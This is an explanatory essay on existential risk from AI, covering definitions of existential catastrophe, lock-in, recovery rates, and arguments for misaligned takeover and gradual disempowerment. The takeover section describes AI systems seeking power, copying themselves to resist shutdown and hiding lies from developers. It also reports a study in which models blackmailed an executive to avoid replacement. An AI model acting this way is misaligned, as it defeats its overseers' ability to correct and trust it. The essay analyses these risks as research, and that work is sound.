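# Existential risk from AI as irreversible, unintended change to society's long-run trajectory

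## What is an existential catastrophe, and what is society's long-run trajectory?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, which is an event that ends humanity early or permanently destroys most of the value its future could have had. The concept is older than today's AI systems. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) applied it to nuclear war, engineered viruses, asteroid impacts and badly programmed machines. Most harms from AI are much smaller than an existential catastrophe, and they also differ in kind.

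In one case, a hospital's AI system leaks the medical records of two million patients. Some of the harm to patients is permanent, because nobody can make a stranger forget a diagnosis, but the hospital can fix the flaw, courts can award compensation, and society carries on much as before. In a second case, a group uses an AI system to help design a virus, and the resulting pandemic kills hundreds of millions of people. Civilisation may or may not recover. In a third case, nobody dies, at least at first, but companies and governments hand one decision after another to AI systems until people can no longer take the decisions back, and people never regain control.

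The pandemic would rank first by number of deaths, but the transfer of control might change the course of civilisation more because it is permanent.

### The definitions

Bostrom's 2002 paper sorts risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity ("endurable" or "terminal"). A stolen car is a personal and endurable loss, genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal, and a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

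*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) changed the wording slightly. Extinction now had to be premature, and the potential at stake became potential "for desirable future development". The word "premature" matters because humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe runs down, and on Bostrom's account a civilisation that had achieved much of its potential before then would be a success. The word "desirable" makes a value judgement explicit, since two people could agree on every fact about some distant future and still disagree about whether it was a catastrophe.

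In a Future of Life Institute podcast interview about his book *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord gave a shorter definition of an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential". By potential, Ord means the set of futures that people could still bring about, and its value is that of the best future realistically within reach. Extinction reduces the set to a single future, one without people. A collapse with no recovery leaves a few meagre options. A world stuck under a dreadful political or economic system also has options left, but they are all among the bad futures in the original set.

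These definitions use "humanity" loosely. Bostrom uses it for intelligent life that began on Earth, whatever its species. Ord, in a passage quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*, includes any new moral agents that people give rise to, and adds that the value of animals and the environment also counts. So replacing *Homo sapiens* with worthy successors would not automatically be a catastrophe, though this conclusion is awkward when the successors might be machines.

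In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) argues that defining existential catastrophe as extinction is too narrow for the worries people have. A nuclear war could permanently reduce the survivors to subsistence farming. Climate change could permanently cut the number of people the Earth can support without bringing extinction any closer. Greaves's working definition therefore uses early extinction as a benchmark and includes any outcome that is about as bad. This works only if early extinction is enormously bad, which some philosophers deny. They may doubt that it is a loss if people never come to exist, or give far more weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness. Greaves notes that even these philosophers would probably want a word for a permanent worldwide tyranny.

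A definition of existential catastrophe must also settle when one has occurred. Suppose a regime uses AI to seize the whole world and looks impossible to overthrow. If "catastrophe" refers to the value humanity actually loses, nobody living under the regime could be certain that one had occurred, because the regime might still fall. Greaves leans towards a definition based on expected value, which weights the value of each possible outcome by its probability. On that definition, the seizure is a catastrophe as soon as it happens, because the expected value of humanity's future has fallen sharply. This definition seems more useful to anyone who has to act beforehand, though it leaves open how sure one must be that a loss will last.

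### Four endpoints, and a disaster that humanity survives

In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) divides existential catastrophes into three groups: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, and a world with civilisation intact but "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". For AI, it helps to split the last group by who holds power, which gives four endpoints.

- **Extinction.** Humanity dies out long before it needed to.
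- **Unrecoverable collapse.** People survive but never rebuild an advanced civilisation.
- **Permanent disempowerment.** Humanity loses meaningful influence over its own future, in this context to AI systems. People may be alive, and even comfortable.
- **Permanent tyranny.** Human beings still rule, but only a few of them, and nobody can ever remove them.

Bostrom's 2013 paper observes that one would expect survivors of a collapse to rebuild eventually, so anyone who predicts a permanent collapse needs to explain what would stop them. His 2002 paper gives one possible reason, which is that earlier generations have used up the coal, oil and ores that are easy to reach, and a primitive society might be unable to recover without them. It also acknowledges that surviving records of modern technology would make recovery easier.

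Disempowerment is the least settled of the four, since whether it destroys the value of the future depends on what the AI systems then do. Bostrom describes machines that replace biological minds but have no conscious experience. Their civilisation could be rich and capable with nobody to enjoy it. Greaves points out that AI systems without feelings might instead create great numbers of beings whose lives go well, in which case an impartial observer need not call the takeover an existential catastrophe. Someone who thinks that human self-government matters for its own sake will disagree, and no fact about the machines would settle the argument. Calling disempowerment an existential catastrophe therefore needs more defence than applying the term to a permanent tyranny in which most people live badly.

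All four endpoints differ from a global catastrophe, which is very severe worldwide harm from which recovery may or may not be possible. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Ord mentions one proposed threshold, a single disaster that kills at least a tenth of everyone alive. The Black Death may have reached that threshold, killing between a quarter and a half of Europeans and perhaps one in ten people worldwide, but European civilisation did not collapse. Bostrom classes a conventional world war and a ten-year Nazi-style empire as endurable, but insists that "endurable" does not mean acceptable.

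If the regime in the ten-year empire lasted forever instead, it would be an existential catastrophe, even if no single day under it were any worse. The pandemic in the opening cases, with hundreds of millions dead, is a global catastrophe by most standards. Whether it is also an existential one depends on what the survivors manage to do over the following centuries.

### The trajectory as a curve

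The philosopher Nick Beckstead (2013) argued in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* that what matters most, from a global perspective, is "the general trajectory along which our descendants develop" over millions of years or more. Such a trajectory could be a path through a space with many dimensions, including technology, coordination and wisdom. Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* reduces these to a single dimension, value, so that we can compare changes to the trajectory numerically.

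The result is a graph. Time runs along the horizontal axis from the present to τ, the moment at which humanity's future ends. The height of the curve, *v*(*t*), is how well things are going at time *t*, in units of value per year. A classical utilitarian would read the height as all the happiness in the world at that moment minus all the suffering. Other theories might add knowledge or art, or subtract something for inequality. The total value of the future, *V*, is the area under the curve:

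*V* = ∫₀^τ *v*(*t*) d*t* = (average height) × τ

We can measure an event's effect as the area between the curve with the event and the curve without it.

To illustrate the differences with invented numbers, suppose humanity has a million years ahead, roughly the lifespan of a typical species, and each year is worth one unit, so the whole future is worth a million units.

In a temporary dip, the curve falls and then returns to where it would have been. A disaster that halves the value of every year for fifty years and has no effect afterwards removes 25 units of value, however long the future is.

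In a permanent drop, the curve falls and continues at a lower level. If something made every future year 1 per cent worse, the total value lost would be 10,000 units, and this total grows in proportion to the length of the future. Ord distinguishes a "loss", which reduces every year's value by the same fixed amount, from a "diminution", which reduces it by the same proportion. A diminution therefore removes more value if later centuries would have been much better than the present one.

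If humanity dies out early, the curve stops and all the area to the right of that point is lost. Extinction after a hundred years would mean losing 999,900 units.

A change can be permanent without being existential. The 1 per cent drop removes four hundred times as much value as the fifty-year disaster, but it is not an existential catastrophe because 99 per cent of the future's value remains. The definitions describe the required loss with words like "drastically". Ord suggests in a footnote that a future which kept about a tenth of its value would be near the upper limit of what could count. Permanent tyranny and the worst forms of disempowerment would be drops of this depth, with the line staying close to the horizontal axis for ages. The line could even run below the axis if life contained more bad than good. Every further year would then subtract from the total, and the outcome would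 be worse than extinction.

It is easy to forget to compare a change with what would have happened without it. Ord warns that many apparently permanent improvements only bring forward something that was coming anyway. For example, if one scientist hadn't made a discovery, another usually would have within a few years. The same holds for damage. Suppose the leak of medical records led patients everywhere to give up on privacy, but other pressures would have led them to do so within ten years anyway. The leak would then account for at most ten years of lost privacy, however long the loss lasted.

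This picture assumes that value can be added up and that each portion of it belongs to a particular time. Ord's chapter lists theories that do not fit, among them the view that only the average wellbeing of all the people who will ever live matters. The picture also gives a year in the distant future the same weight as this one, whereas many economists would discount the later year. It leaves out any part of morality that does not concern value, such as rules that nobody may break whatever the benefit. No one can draw the real curve to scale, but it helps to distinguish size from duration. One can use it without accepting the separate argument that the size of the future should dominate present decisions.

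### What "unintended" means

A curve of society's trajectory does not show people's motives. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) is a useful starting point for including them, because it divides AI risks by cause. At the time, analysts mostly classified these risks as either misuse or accidents. Misuse meant that a person used AI unethically, for instance by faking a voice to deceive a victim. An accident meant that the system behaved in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and crashes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, and they added a third category, structural causes. These are the ways in which technology changes people's incentives, and in which existing incentives shape how people build and use technology.

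Their historical example is the European railway system of 1914. On one interpretation, which historians still debate, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise their armies quickly and completely or not at all, and so helped to turn a crisis into a world war, even though the trains ran as designed. AI could similarly destabilise nuclear deterrence. If it helped one state to track another's missile submarines, the second state might fear losing its ability to strike back and escalate early in a crisis for defensive reasons. AI would then have raised the risk of nuclear war even if no AI system took part in the fighting.

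A fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018 shows how accidental and structural causes can overlap. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency braking system to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched that system off because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. The crash was partly an accident, but it also had a structural cause, because a more careful engineer in the same position would have faced the same pressure. Zwetsloot and Dafoe treat a cause as structural when replacing or reforming any one person would hardly change the level of risk.

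Accidents can result from misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intended. In an early and extreme example from Bostrom's 2002 paper, someone asks a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human, to solve a mathematical problem. It turns the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

An AI agent is a system that works towards a goal over many steps, taking actions such as running code or sending messages without a person approving each one. Misalignment matters more in agents than in chatbots because an agent's mistake may take effect before anyone reads about it, while a chatbot's bad answer has no effect until somebody acts on it.

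People can intend an action without intending its permanent result. Those who release a virus intend deaths, but they may not have considered that a permanent collapse could follow, so misuse can also change the long-run trajectory by mistake. In the gradual transfer of control, no one has to act maliciously at any stage. Each company hands over a decision because the AI system is cheaper or faster, and its competitors do the same.

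Bostrom imagines a deliberate seizure of power in which a small group controls the first superintelligence, selects its goals and founds a lasting world government. On the graph, the line after such a coup could look exactly like the line after an unplanned loss of control, so the coup is a good comparison for judging permanence. But the two call for different remedies. One can try to stop a would-be ruler by restricting access to the technology or changing the incentives of people who might abuse it. When the cause is structural, there may be no culprit to stop, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe think the most effective policy, and sometimes the only one, is for companies or countries to change their behaviour together.

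## When does a change count as irreversible?

Nobody living through a change can observe that it is permanent, so calling it irreversible is a forecast. A usable definition must specify what the forecast is about and how sure the forecaster needs to be.

### Value lost and expected value lost

Greaves leans away from defining an existential catastrophe by the value that humanity actually loses. People could still act in advance under this definition, because stopping a takeover that would probably last lowers the risk. But the definition could also make helping a stranger across the road an existential catastrophe. Doing so slightly changes the timing of other people's lives, and so changes who is born later, and one of those people might found a permanent tyranny. Greaves thinks this result is strange but perhaps harmless, since nobody could have foreseen the tyranny and walking past the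 stranger was just as likely to end in disaster.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord proposed the expected-value definition in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (2015) after considering a worldwide totalitarian regime from which humanity has only a slight chance of escaping. If an existential catastrophe must be permanent, the regime's takeover counts as one only if humanity never escapes, although the reasons for avoiding the regime are the same either way.

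Greaves turns the idea into a formula. An event C is an existential catastrophe if it removes a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future:

*EV*(now) − *EV*(if C) > α × [*EV*(now) − *EV*(if X)]

*EV* is expected value, calculated from what an evaluator knows at the time, and X is the immediate but painless extinction of humanity. The left side is the expected value that C would destroy. The bracket on the right is all the expected value at stake, and α is the fraction of it that C must destroy. Greaves suggests setting α at 90 per cent but also finds 50 per cent reasonable, because the concept is vague.

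Suppose the future has an expected value of a million units, and extinction would reduce that to zero. A dictatorship takes over, and its years are worth nothing on balance. People have a 1 per cent chance of overthrowing it and regaining everything. The expected value drops to 10,000 units, a loss of 99 per cent, so the takeover is an existential catastrophe on either threshold even though escape remains possible. If the last chance of escape later disappears, the remaining 10,000 units are lost too. Cotton-Barratt and Ord would count that as another existential catastrophe, because they measure the loss against whatever value is left.

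Defining an irreversible change as one from which recovery is impossible would not help, because no change would qualify. Greaves points out that a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore even an extinct humanity, down to the last atom.

A large expected loss need not be permanent, however. Greaves imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century and tortures them all. The sadist then dies, and after 2200 life is back to normal. The suffering could outweigh all the good expected from later centuries, in which case the formula would count it as an existential catastrophe. Anyone who wants to exclude such cases can add a test of permanence, which requires that at every later date a large fraction of the value from that date onwards is still missing. The sadist's case fails this test because nothing is missing after 2200.

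### A lock-in that only the rulers know about

Greaves uses a case called "Secret lock-in" to show a difficulty with the words "if C" in the formula. A totalitarian dictatorship takes over the world, and life becomes grim for nearly everyone. A resistance forms, and its members reasonably hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes. In fact, AI technology has made the regime permanent, but only the dictators' inner circle knows. Greaves's intuition is that the catastrophe happened at the takeover. If the public ever discovered the truth, they would be learning about a catastrophe that had already occurred.

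Tracking how people's expectations change over time would give the wrong date for a takeover that the public discovers only later, because their hopes would fall when they discovered it, not when it happened. Extinction would be even harder to detect this way, since nobody would be left whose expectations could fall. The formula therefore needs a way to suppose that an event happens, whether or not anyone notices it.

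Conditioning treats the event as news. It discards every possible world in which the event does not happen and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Suppose the public thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the regime is locked in, and suppose the future is worth nothing if it is and a million units if it is not. The expected value is 900,000 units. Compelling evidence of lock-in rarely turns up unless the lock-in is real, so conditioning on the discovery of such evidence raises the probability of lock-in to, say, 99 per cent and lowers the expected value to 10,000. That is a loss of nearly 99 per cent, so the discovery itself counts as an existential catastrophe.

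Counterfactual imaging treats the event as a change to the world. For each possible world in which nobody finds the evidence, we consider what would have happened if somebody had, holding the past fixed. Finding a document does not cause a regime to become permanent, so the probability of a world with lock-in moves to a world with lock-in and true evidence, while the probability of a world without lock-in moves to one without lock-in where the evidence is misleading, perhaps because it was forged. The chance of lock-in stays at 10 per cent and the expected value at 900,000, so the discovery is not a catastrophe. The takeover is still a catastrophe, provided the event is a takeover by a regime with that technology, because the technology causes the lock-in.

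Similarly, a barometer's falling needle signals a storm, but pushing the needle down with a finger does not cause one.

Greaves holds this view mildly. Counting the discovery as a catastrophe would probably not misdirect anyone's efforts, since people could hardly make the bad news less likely without also giving up the chance of good news. She also considers replacing the evaluator's probabilities with objective chances of the kind people refer to when discussing politics, as when President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis "between one out of three and even". The chance that a regime is permanent could then be close to 1 even if nobody suspected it. But it is hard to decide which theory to take the chances from, since psychology and political science might give different ones.

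### Lock-in and persistent path-dependence

A feature of society can be "locked in" without being bad. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) defines a feature of humanity's long-term future as locked in at a particular time if there was notable uncertainty about it before then and significantly less afterwards, with far fewer possibilities still having a non-trivial probability. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, which the paper defines as AI that can do any relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as a human.) Human extinction qualifies, as would the departure of independent groups into space in different directions, if worldwide coordination then became permanently infeasible.

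The relevant uncertainty is that of an imaginary, extremely well-informed observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours but still cannot predict things like the weather. This observer would not share the resistance's hopes in "Secret lock-in". Imagining such an observer also lets less informed people express their own doubt, for instance by assigning a 50 per cent chance that some institution is very stable.

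Ord had defined lock-in by ability, as a state in which key aspects of civilisation's future are "almost impossible to change". Finnveden and colleagues avoid this definition because it is often unclear who is able to do what. For example, an AI system designed to dislike a certain change could in one sense make it, but never will. They acknowledge that their own definition does not distinguish a rash decision to fix one person's current opinions from the settled views of a thoughtful society that remains open to argument.

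In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill prefers the term "persistent path-dependence", which he applies to effects that meet three conditions. The effect must be path-dependent, meaning it could easily not have occurred if history had gone differently. It must be extremely persistent, meaning we can expect it to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, assuming that lifetime is long. And it must predictably change the expected value of the future, even the very distant future.

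An action can cause a long-lasting change that doesn't matter. *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (Tarsney, 2023) gives the example of burying a corrosion-resistant object deep underground. The object will probably still be there in a million years, and it would not have been there otherwise, but it makes no difference to how well anyone's life goes.

MacAskill thinks that lock-in is basically a large amount of predictable path-dependence, and that no bright line separates it from weaker kinds. For example, the chance of one-party rule in the long run might rise from 50 to 60 per cent after an election, to 90 per cent after a war, and to 99.9 per cent after a coup. Nothing determines which of these events was the lock-in, because there is no agreed threshold for "notable" uncertainty or a "significant" reduction in it. Society can also keep changing after lock-in. If either the United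 States or China came to dominate the world after superintelligence arrived, its form of government might continue to change dramatically, but which country won could still affect how well the long-run future went.

### Permanence as a matter of degree

No sharp cutoff separates reversible from irreversible changes, so measuring permanence on a scale is more useful. A simple measure is the recovery rate, *h*, the chance per year that people undo a harmful change that has lasted until then. If *h* is small and the same every year, the chance that the change still holds after *T* years is very nearly exp(−*hT*), and the average duration is 1/*h* years.

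| Recovery rate per year | Average duration | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 500 years | Chance of lasting 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 years | 37% | 0.7% | practically zero |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 90% | 61% | 0.005% |
| 0.001% | 100,000 years | 99.9% | 99.5% | 90% |

As the 100-year column shows, a change that will last a thousand years on average and one that will last a hundred thousand will both probably survive their first century. Watching a change for a hundred years would therefore barely help us tell which kind it is.

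Whether a change with a given annual chance of reversal counts as irreversible also depends on how long civilisation would otherwise continue. If the chance is 0.001 per cent a year, the change can be expected to last for about 95 per cent of a 10,000-year future, but only a tenth of a million-year one.

This model has a precedent in Tarsney's paper on attempts to make a lasting difference to the far future. The paper allows for outside events that cancel the difference, which the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of it calls "exogenous nullifying events". Tarsney also converts forecasts over a century into constant annual rates, so that even odds over a hundred years become about 0.69 per cent a year. Someone who gives a dictatorship a 50 per cent chance of falling within a century is in effect using that figure for *h*.

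### Why the recovery rate could fall

If *h* stays constant at any level above zero, every change ends eventually. If *h* falls quickly enough, some changes never do.

Forethought describes one way this could happen, which it calls "lock-in escape velocity". The leaders of a world government are secure for only ten years, but they use that time to make themselves secure for another twenty, and those twenty to prepare for another forty. Suppose their chance of losing power is 10 per cent in the first period, 5 per cent in the second, 2.5 per cent in the third, and so on. The regime would then have about an 81 per cent chance of never falling, even though its risk of losing power started at about 1 per cent a year. If the risk stayed at 10 per cent in each period, the regime would almost certainly fall eventually, but it would have about one chance in three of lasting 10,000 years.

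Finnveden and colleagues similarly argue that a ruling group does not need to commit the resources for total stability at the start, have all the technology for it, or even have decided what it wants to preserve. They also argue that some causes of past collapses could fade. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after twelve years because Germany lost a war, but a world government would have no foreign enemies. Still, removing one cause may not lower *h* by much. They cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people did not age.

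An estimate of *h* can also fall when the regime itself has not changed. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) shows that things that have lasted a long time can tend to last longer still without becoming sturdier, because uncertainty about a constant rate is enough to produce this effect. Suppose observers think a regime's recovery rate is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 0.001 per cent a year, which averages about 0.5 per cent. If the regime is still standing after 500 years, the higher rate is very unlikely, and the average estimate drops below 0.01 per cent even though the regime has not become more entrenched.

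This inference depends on not knowing the death rate. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, a critique of Gott's rule for forecasting how long something will last from its age alone, explains that a long past is no evidence of a long future when the death rate is known and constant. It adds that for some things, such as human beings, the rate eventually rises with age. A dictatorship could likewise become more brittle as it ages. Age alone is therefore weak evidence that a change is permanent, much weaker than a mechanism that actively closes off ways of reversing it.

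### What an assessor could check

There is no record of past world dictatorships from which to calculate *h*. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) separate the chance of a catastrophe from the chance of recovering from it. They define recoverability, *Q*, as the probability of avoiding extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment, given that AI has contributed to a civilisation-scale catastrophe. Irreversibility is 1 − *Q*. If the chance of such a catastrophe is 10 per cent and *Q* is 80 per cent, the chance of a catastrophe accompanied by permanent loss is 2 per cent. Permanent losses that occur without such a catastrophe, including gradual disempowerment, have to be added separately.

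Recoverability and irreversibility are complementary probabilities, but Sienicki and Sienicki require more evidence before anyone declares that an irreversible loss has occurred. A low *Q* is a pessimistic forecast and does not establish that the loss is already permanent. Nor does long duration, because a collapse could last for centuries while the survivors kept the means to rebuild. An assessor who finds no recovery by a certain date should report only that. To claim irreversibility, the assessor must also explain why every realistic route to recovery will remain closed.

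*Q* can also be misleading as a measure of progress. A policy that mainly prevented the milder catastrophes might reduce the total risk but still lower *Q*, because the remaining catastrophes would be worse on average.

Sienicki and Sienicki identify several conditions for recovery that an assessor could examine in advance:

- **Surviving alternatives.** People need a way to replace an AI system or to run essential services without it. A backup is worth little if it depends on the same infrastructure as the system it is supposed to replace.
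- **People able to act.** Somebody must have the authority to challenge or stop the system, as well as the information and resources to use that authority. Formal powers can persist after real influence has gone.
- **Knowledge.** Enough people must still understand the work to take it over or rebuild it.
- **Time to intervene.** Detecting a problem helps only if it happens while a response could still work.

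Researchers can test some of these conditions by measuring how often supervisors detect a specified dangerous behaviour in time, how often an intervention then succeeds, and how often an organisation restores its essential functions after a disruption. For example, a government office could suspend its AI system for a week and see whether the staff can still process claims. Success would not show that a whole civilisation could recover, and Sienicki and Sienicki give no numerical estimate of *Q* for a worldwide catastrophe. But repeating the exercise over several years could reveal a trend. If the employees who know how to do the work retire and nobody trains replacements, the recovery rate falls even though no one has tried to entrench anything.

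## How could AI permanently change society's course without anyone intending it?

People could lose control of their future to AI systems quickly or slowly. In a takeover, misaligned systems gain power and stop people from taking it back. In gradual disempowerment, people hand over control one task at a time until they can no longer reverse the process. Either could happen without anyone wanting it. The best-known arguments focus more on how the loss of control would begin than on whether it would last.

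### Takeover by misaligned systems

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) contains the classic statement of the takeover argument. The argument covers the period up to 2070 and has six premises, each conditional on the earlier ones.

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks which bring power, such as science, persuasion or military strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, using a reasonably accurate model of what gaining power would achieve.
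2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy anyway.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause, say, more than a trillion dollars of damage.
5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
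6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe.

Money, computing hardware and freedom from interference help with almost any long-term goal, so an AI system that plans well has a reason to acquire them even if nobody gave it the goal of ruling people. Carlsmith compares this with a nuclear accident. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up, but a capable system with a conflicting goal would also resist the people trying to stop it.

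The fifth premise combines the claim that nearly everyone loses power with the claim that the loss is permanent. If nearly everyone lost power for forty years and then regained it, the premise would be false, however bad those years had been. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which maps Carlsmith's premises onto its own, also places permanence in the step from power-seeking to disempowerment.

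Carlsmith expects the loss to last mostly because the systems would keep resisting attempts to reverse it. If a system has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers, removing it might mean shutting down the internet. People might then agree to share power with it, but Carlsmith doubts that this would be stable, because a system with long-term goals would still have a reason to gain more. Many AI systems competing with one another could also leave people without power, just as chimpanzees have no say in a human world that no single person or institution rules.

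Carlsmith thinks people might well correct the problem between the fourth premise and the fifth. A misaligned system would need hardware, money, secrecy and perhaps human help, and its opponents would have AI systems of their own. Failures in weaker systems would serve as warnings, and the public response could reach far beyond the system at fault. Nuclear accidents led the United States and other countries to cut back on nuclear power, possibly more than they should have. Societies have also not pursued human cloning, mainly for ethical reasons.

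But warnings may not be enough. If developers penalise a system for lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies they would detect. More capable systems are also better at predicting what people will notice, so warnings could become rarer as the danger grows. Some developers may also go ahead even when the danger is widely known. Carlsmith compares this to climate change, which is still getting worse even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s.

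*The Problem* (2024), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about advanced AI, makes a shorter and far more confident case. It argues that AI progress will not stop at the human level, that superintelligence will very probably pursue goals, and that those goals will very probably be the wrong ones. To illustrate the first point, it cites the board game Go, where within a year AI went from never having won a match against even the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the best. If researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods, MIRI expects human extinction, though it thinks a sufficiently aggressive policy response could prevent this.

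Carlsmith does not assume such a rapid rise. A slower rise would improve the chance of correction by leaving time to learn from failures. Carlsmith's version needs a separate argument that the change would be permanent, because disempowered people might still be alive and trying to regain power. MIRI's version does not need this argument, since extinction leaves nobody to recover.

Research on current models bears mainly on the third and fourth premises. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that to undermine human control, a system needs both the necessary abilities and a propensity to use them against people's intentions. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic tested 16 leading models for such a propensity. They gave each model control of a fictional company's email, where it could learn that an executive planned to replace it and was having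 an affair. In one version of the test, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96 per cent of runs.

The researchers designed the situation to leave the model few other options, and they knew of no similar case in real use. The result is evidence that a model can act against its operators to avoid replacement, at least in a contrived setting. It is much weaker evidence for the kind of goal Carlsmith's argument depends on, one that persists across months of ordinary work and makes it worthwhile to wait for a better opportunity.

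### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could also lose control without any AI system seeking power. Economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well at present, partly because people steer them deliberately by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also need human work and thought to run, so they tend to fail if they neglect people for too long. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to overlook because every known society has had it.

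In the United States, consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending in the economy, and about 60 per cent of national income has gone to workers for over a century. Shops sell coffee because people have money to buy it, and most people get that money from work. If AI systems do nearly all work better and more cheaply than people, workers lose that income. Companies that have a person check every decision also lose business to those that don't.

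The expectation of automation can affect the workforce before the technology is ready. Students avoid training for jobs they think will disappear, and employers stop paying for the training. Fewer people can then do the work, which makes automating it more necessary.

In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay rich in absolute terms through shares or government payments but make a shrinking fraction of economic decisions. Rising output could hide the change. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and some people cannot afford necessities even though the economy is very wealthy.

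States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which has given rulers a reason to provide schools and extend political rights. Governments funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them. Taxes on AI companies could have the same effect. Even in dictatorships, police officers and soldiers can refuse an order, and automating their work would remove that safeguard. Elections might continue, but politicians would increasingly rely on AI systems to understand the law and work out how to change it.

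Cultures have depended on people to carry them, so an idea that ruined the communities holding it usually disappeared with them. This limited how harmful an idea could become. AI systems that create and pass on ideas among themselves would weaken that limit. Kulveit and colleagues see a small early sign in "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, the posts became training data, and a few lines of prompting could later produce similar behaviour in models from other companies.

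Each of these changes can speed up the others. Companies that profit from replacing workers with AI can spend the profits on lobbying and advertising. Looser rules and friendlier public opinion then let them replace more workers. The tobacco industry influenced governments and attitudes in a similar way for decades, but it still needed human employees and customers.

The obvious remedies can move the problem elsewhere. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. Households can buy things again, but their income now comes from a government that no longer needs their taxes. If citizens also ask that government to protect them from AI propaganda, they give it more power over what they read and hear.

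Every AI system could do exactly what its operator asked while the combined result drifted away from what people want, so solving misalignment in individual systems would not be enough. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) therefore classes gradual loss of control as an unintentional risk with many agents and no single defining event. According to the paper, much of the risk management has to happen after development, when societies decide how to use AI and how to meet people's needs.

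### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this scenario includes only the feedback that makes matters worse. People notice what is happening to them, disagree about it and organise. They also act on expectations. A rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail, because customers withdraw their money. Similarly, a widespread belief that AI is about to take over could cause upheaval before AI capable of it exists. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a "social singularity".

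The objection makes it less plausible that people would lose power smoothly. Kulveit and colleagues explain why resistance would be difficult, but neither their argument nor Jedlička's establishes whether it would succeed. Jedlička counts lock-in among the social processes that could shape the outcome, and a violent conflict over AI might leave people with less control than they had before.

Another reply to the worry about disempowerment is that people would keep their political rights. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which defends a corporate legal form for AI agents, notes that humans could still vote, regulate AI and redistribute its profits. This reply works as long as votes bind the government. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that they would, because they think a state that needs nothing from its voters has less reason to obey them.

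*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes how humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. Someone who hires an accountant no longer does the sums but still controls the money, provided they can dismiss the accountant and find a replacement. On this view, disempowerment is better measured by whether people could still change the result than by how many tasks they have handed to AI.

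The economic replies are the most hopeful. Cattle and other domesticated species have done well in numbers beside a far more powerful partner, and an enormously productive AI economy might support all of humanity with a tiny fraction of its output. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) answers with a model of when the stronger side continues to cooperate. The gains from trading with people fall to zero as AI systems stop depending on them, and people's bargaining position protects them only while

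AI's dependence on people + AI's cost of fighting them > the share of resources people need.

Suppose people need 5 per cent of all resources, their work is worth 8 per cent to the AI systems, and those systems would lose 2 per cent in a conflict. Cooperation is then worth 10 per cent to the systems, which is more than the 5 per cent people need, so people are safe. If robots reduce the value of human work to 1 per cent, cooperation is worth only 3 per cent and people are no longer safe, even though nobody has become hostile.

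The model assumes that AI systems always want more, which the paper accepts could be false. The paper also accepts that people would be protected if laws still bound AI systems after people had lost their leverage. Much of the disagreement over gradual disempowerment is about whether such laws are possible. Human societies protect some people with little bargaining power, such as young children and the very old, but other humans who care about them enforce those protections.

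### What could make either outcome last

Rivals, deaths, new technology and rebellions have brought down past governments and empires, and AI could remove several of these sources of change.

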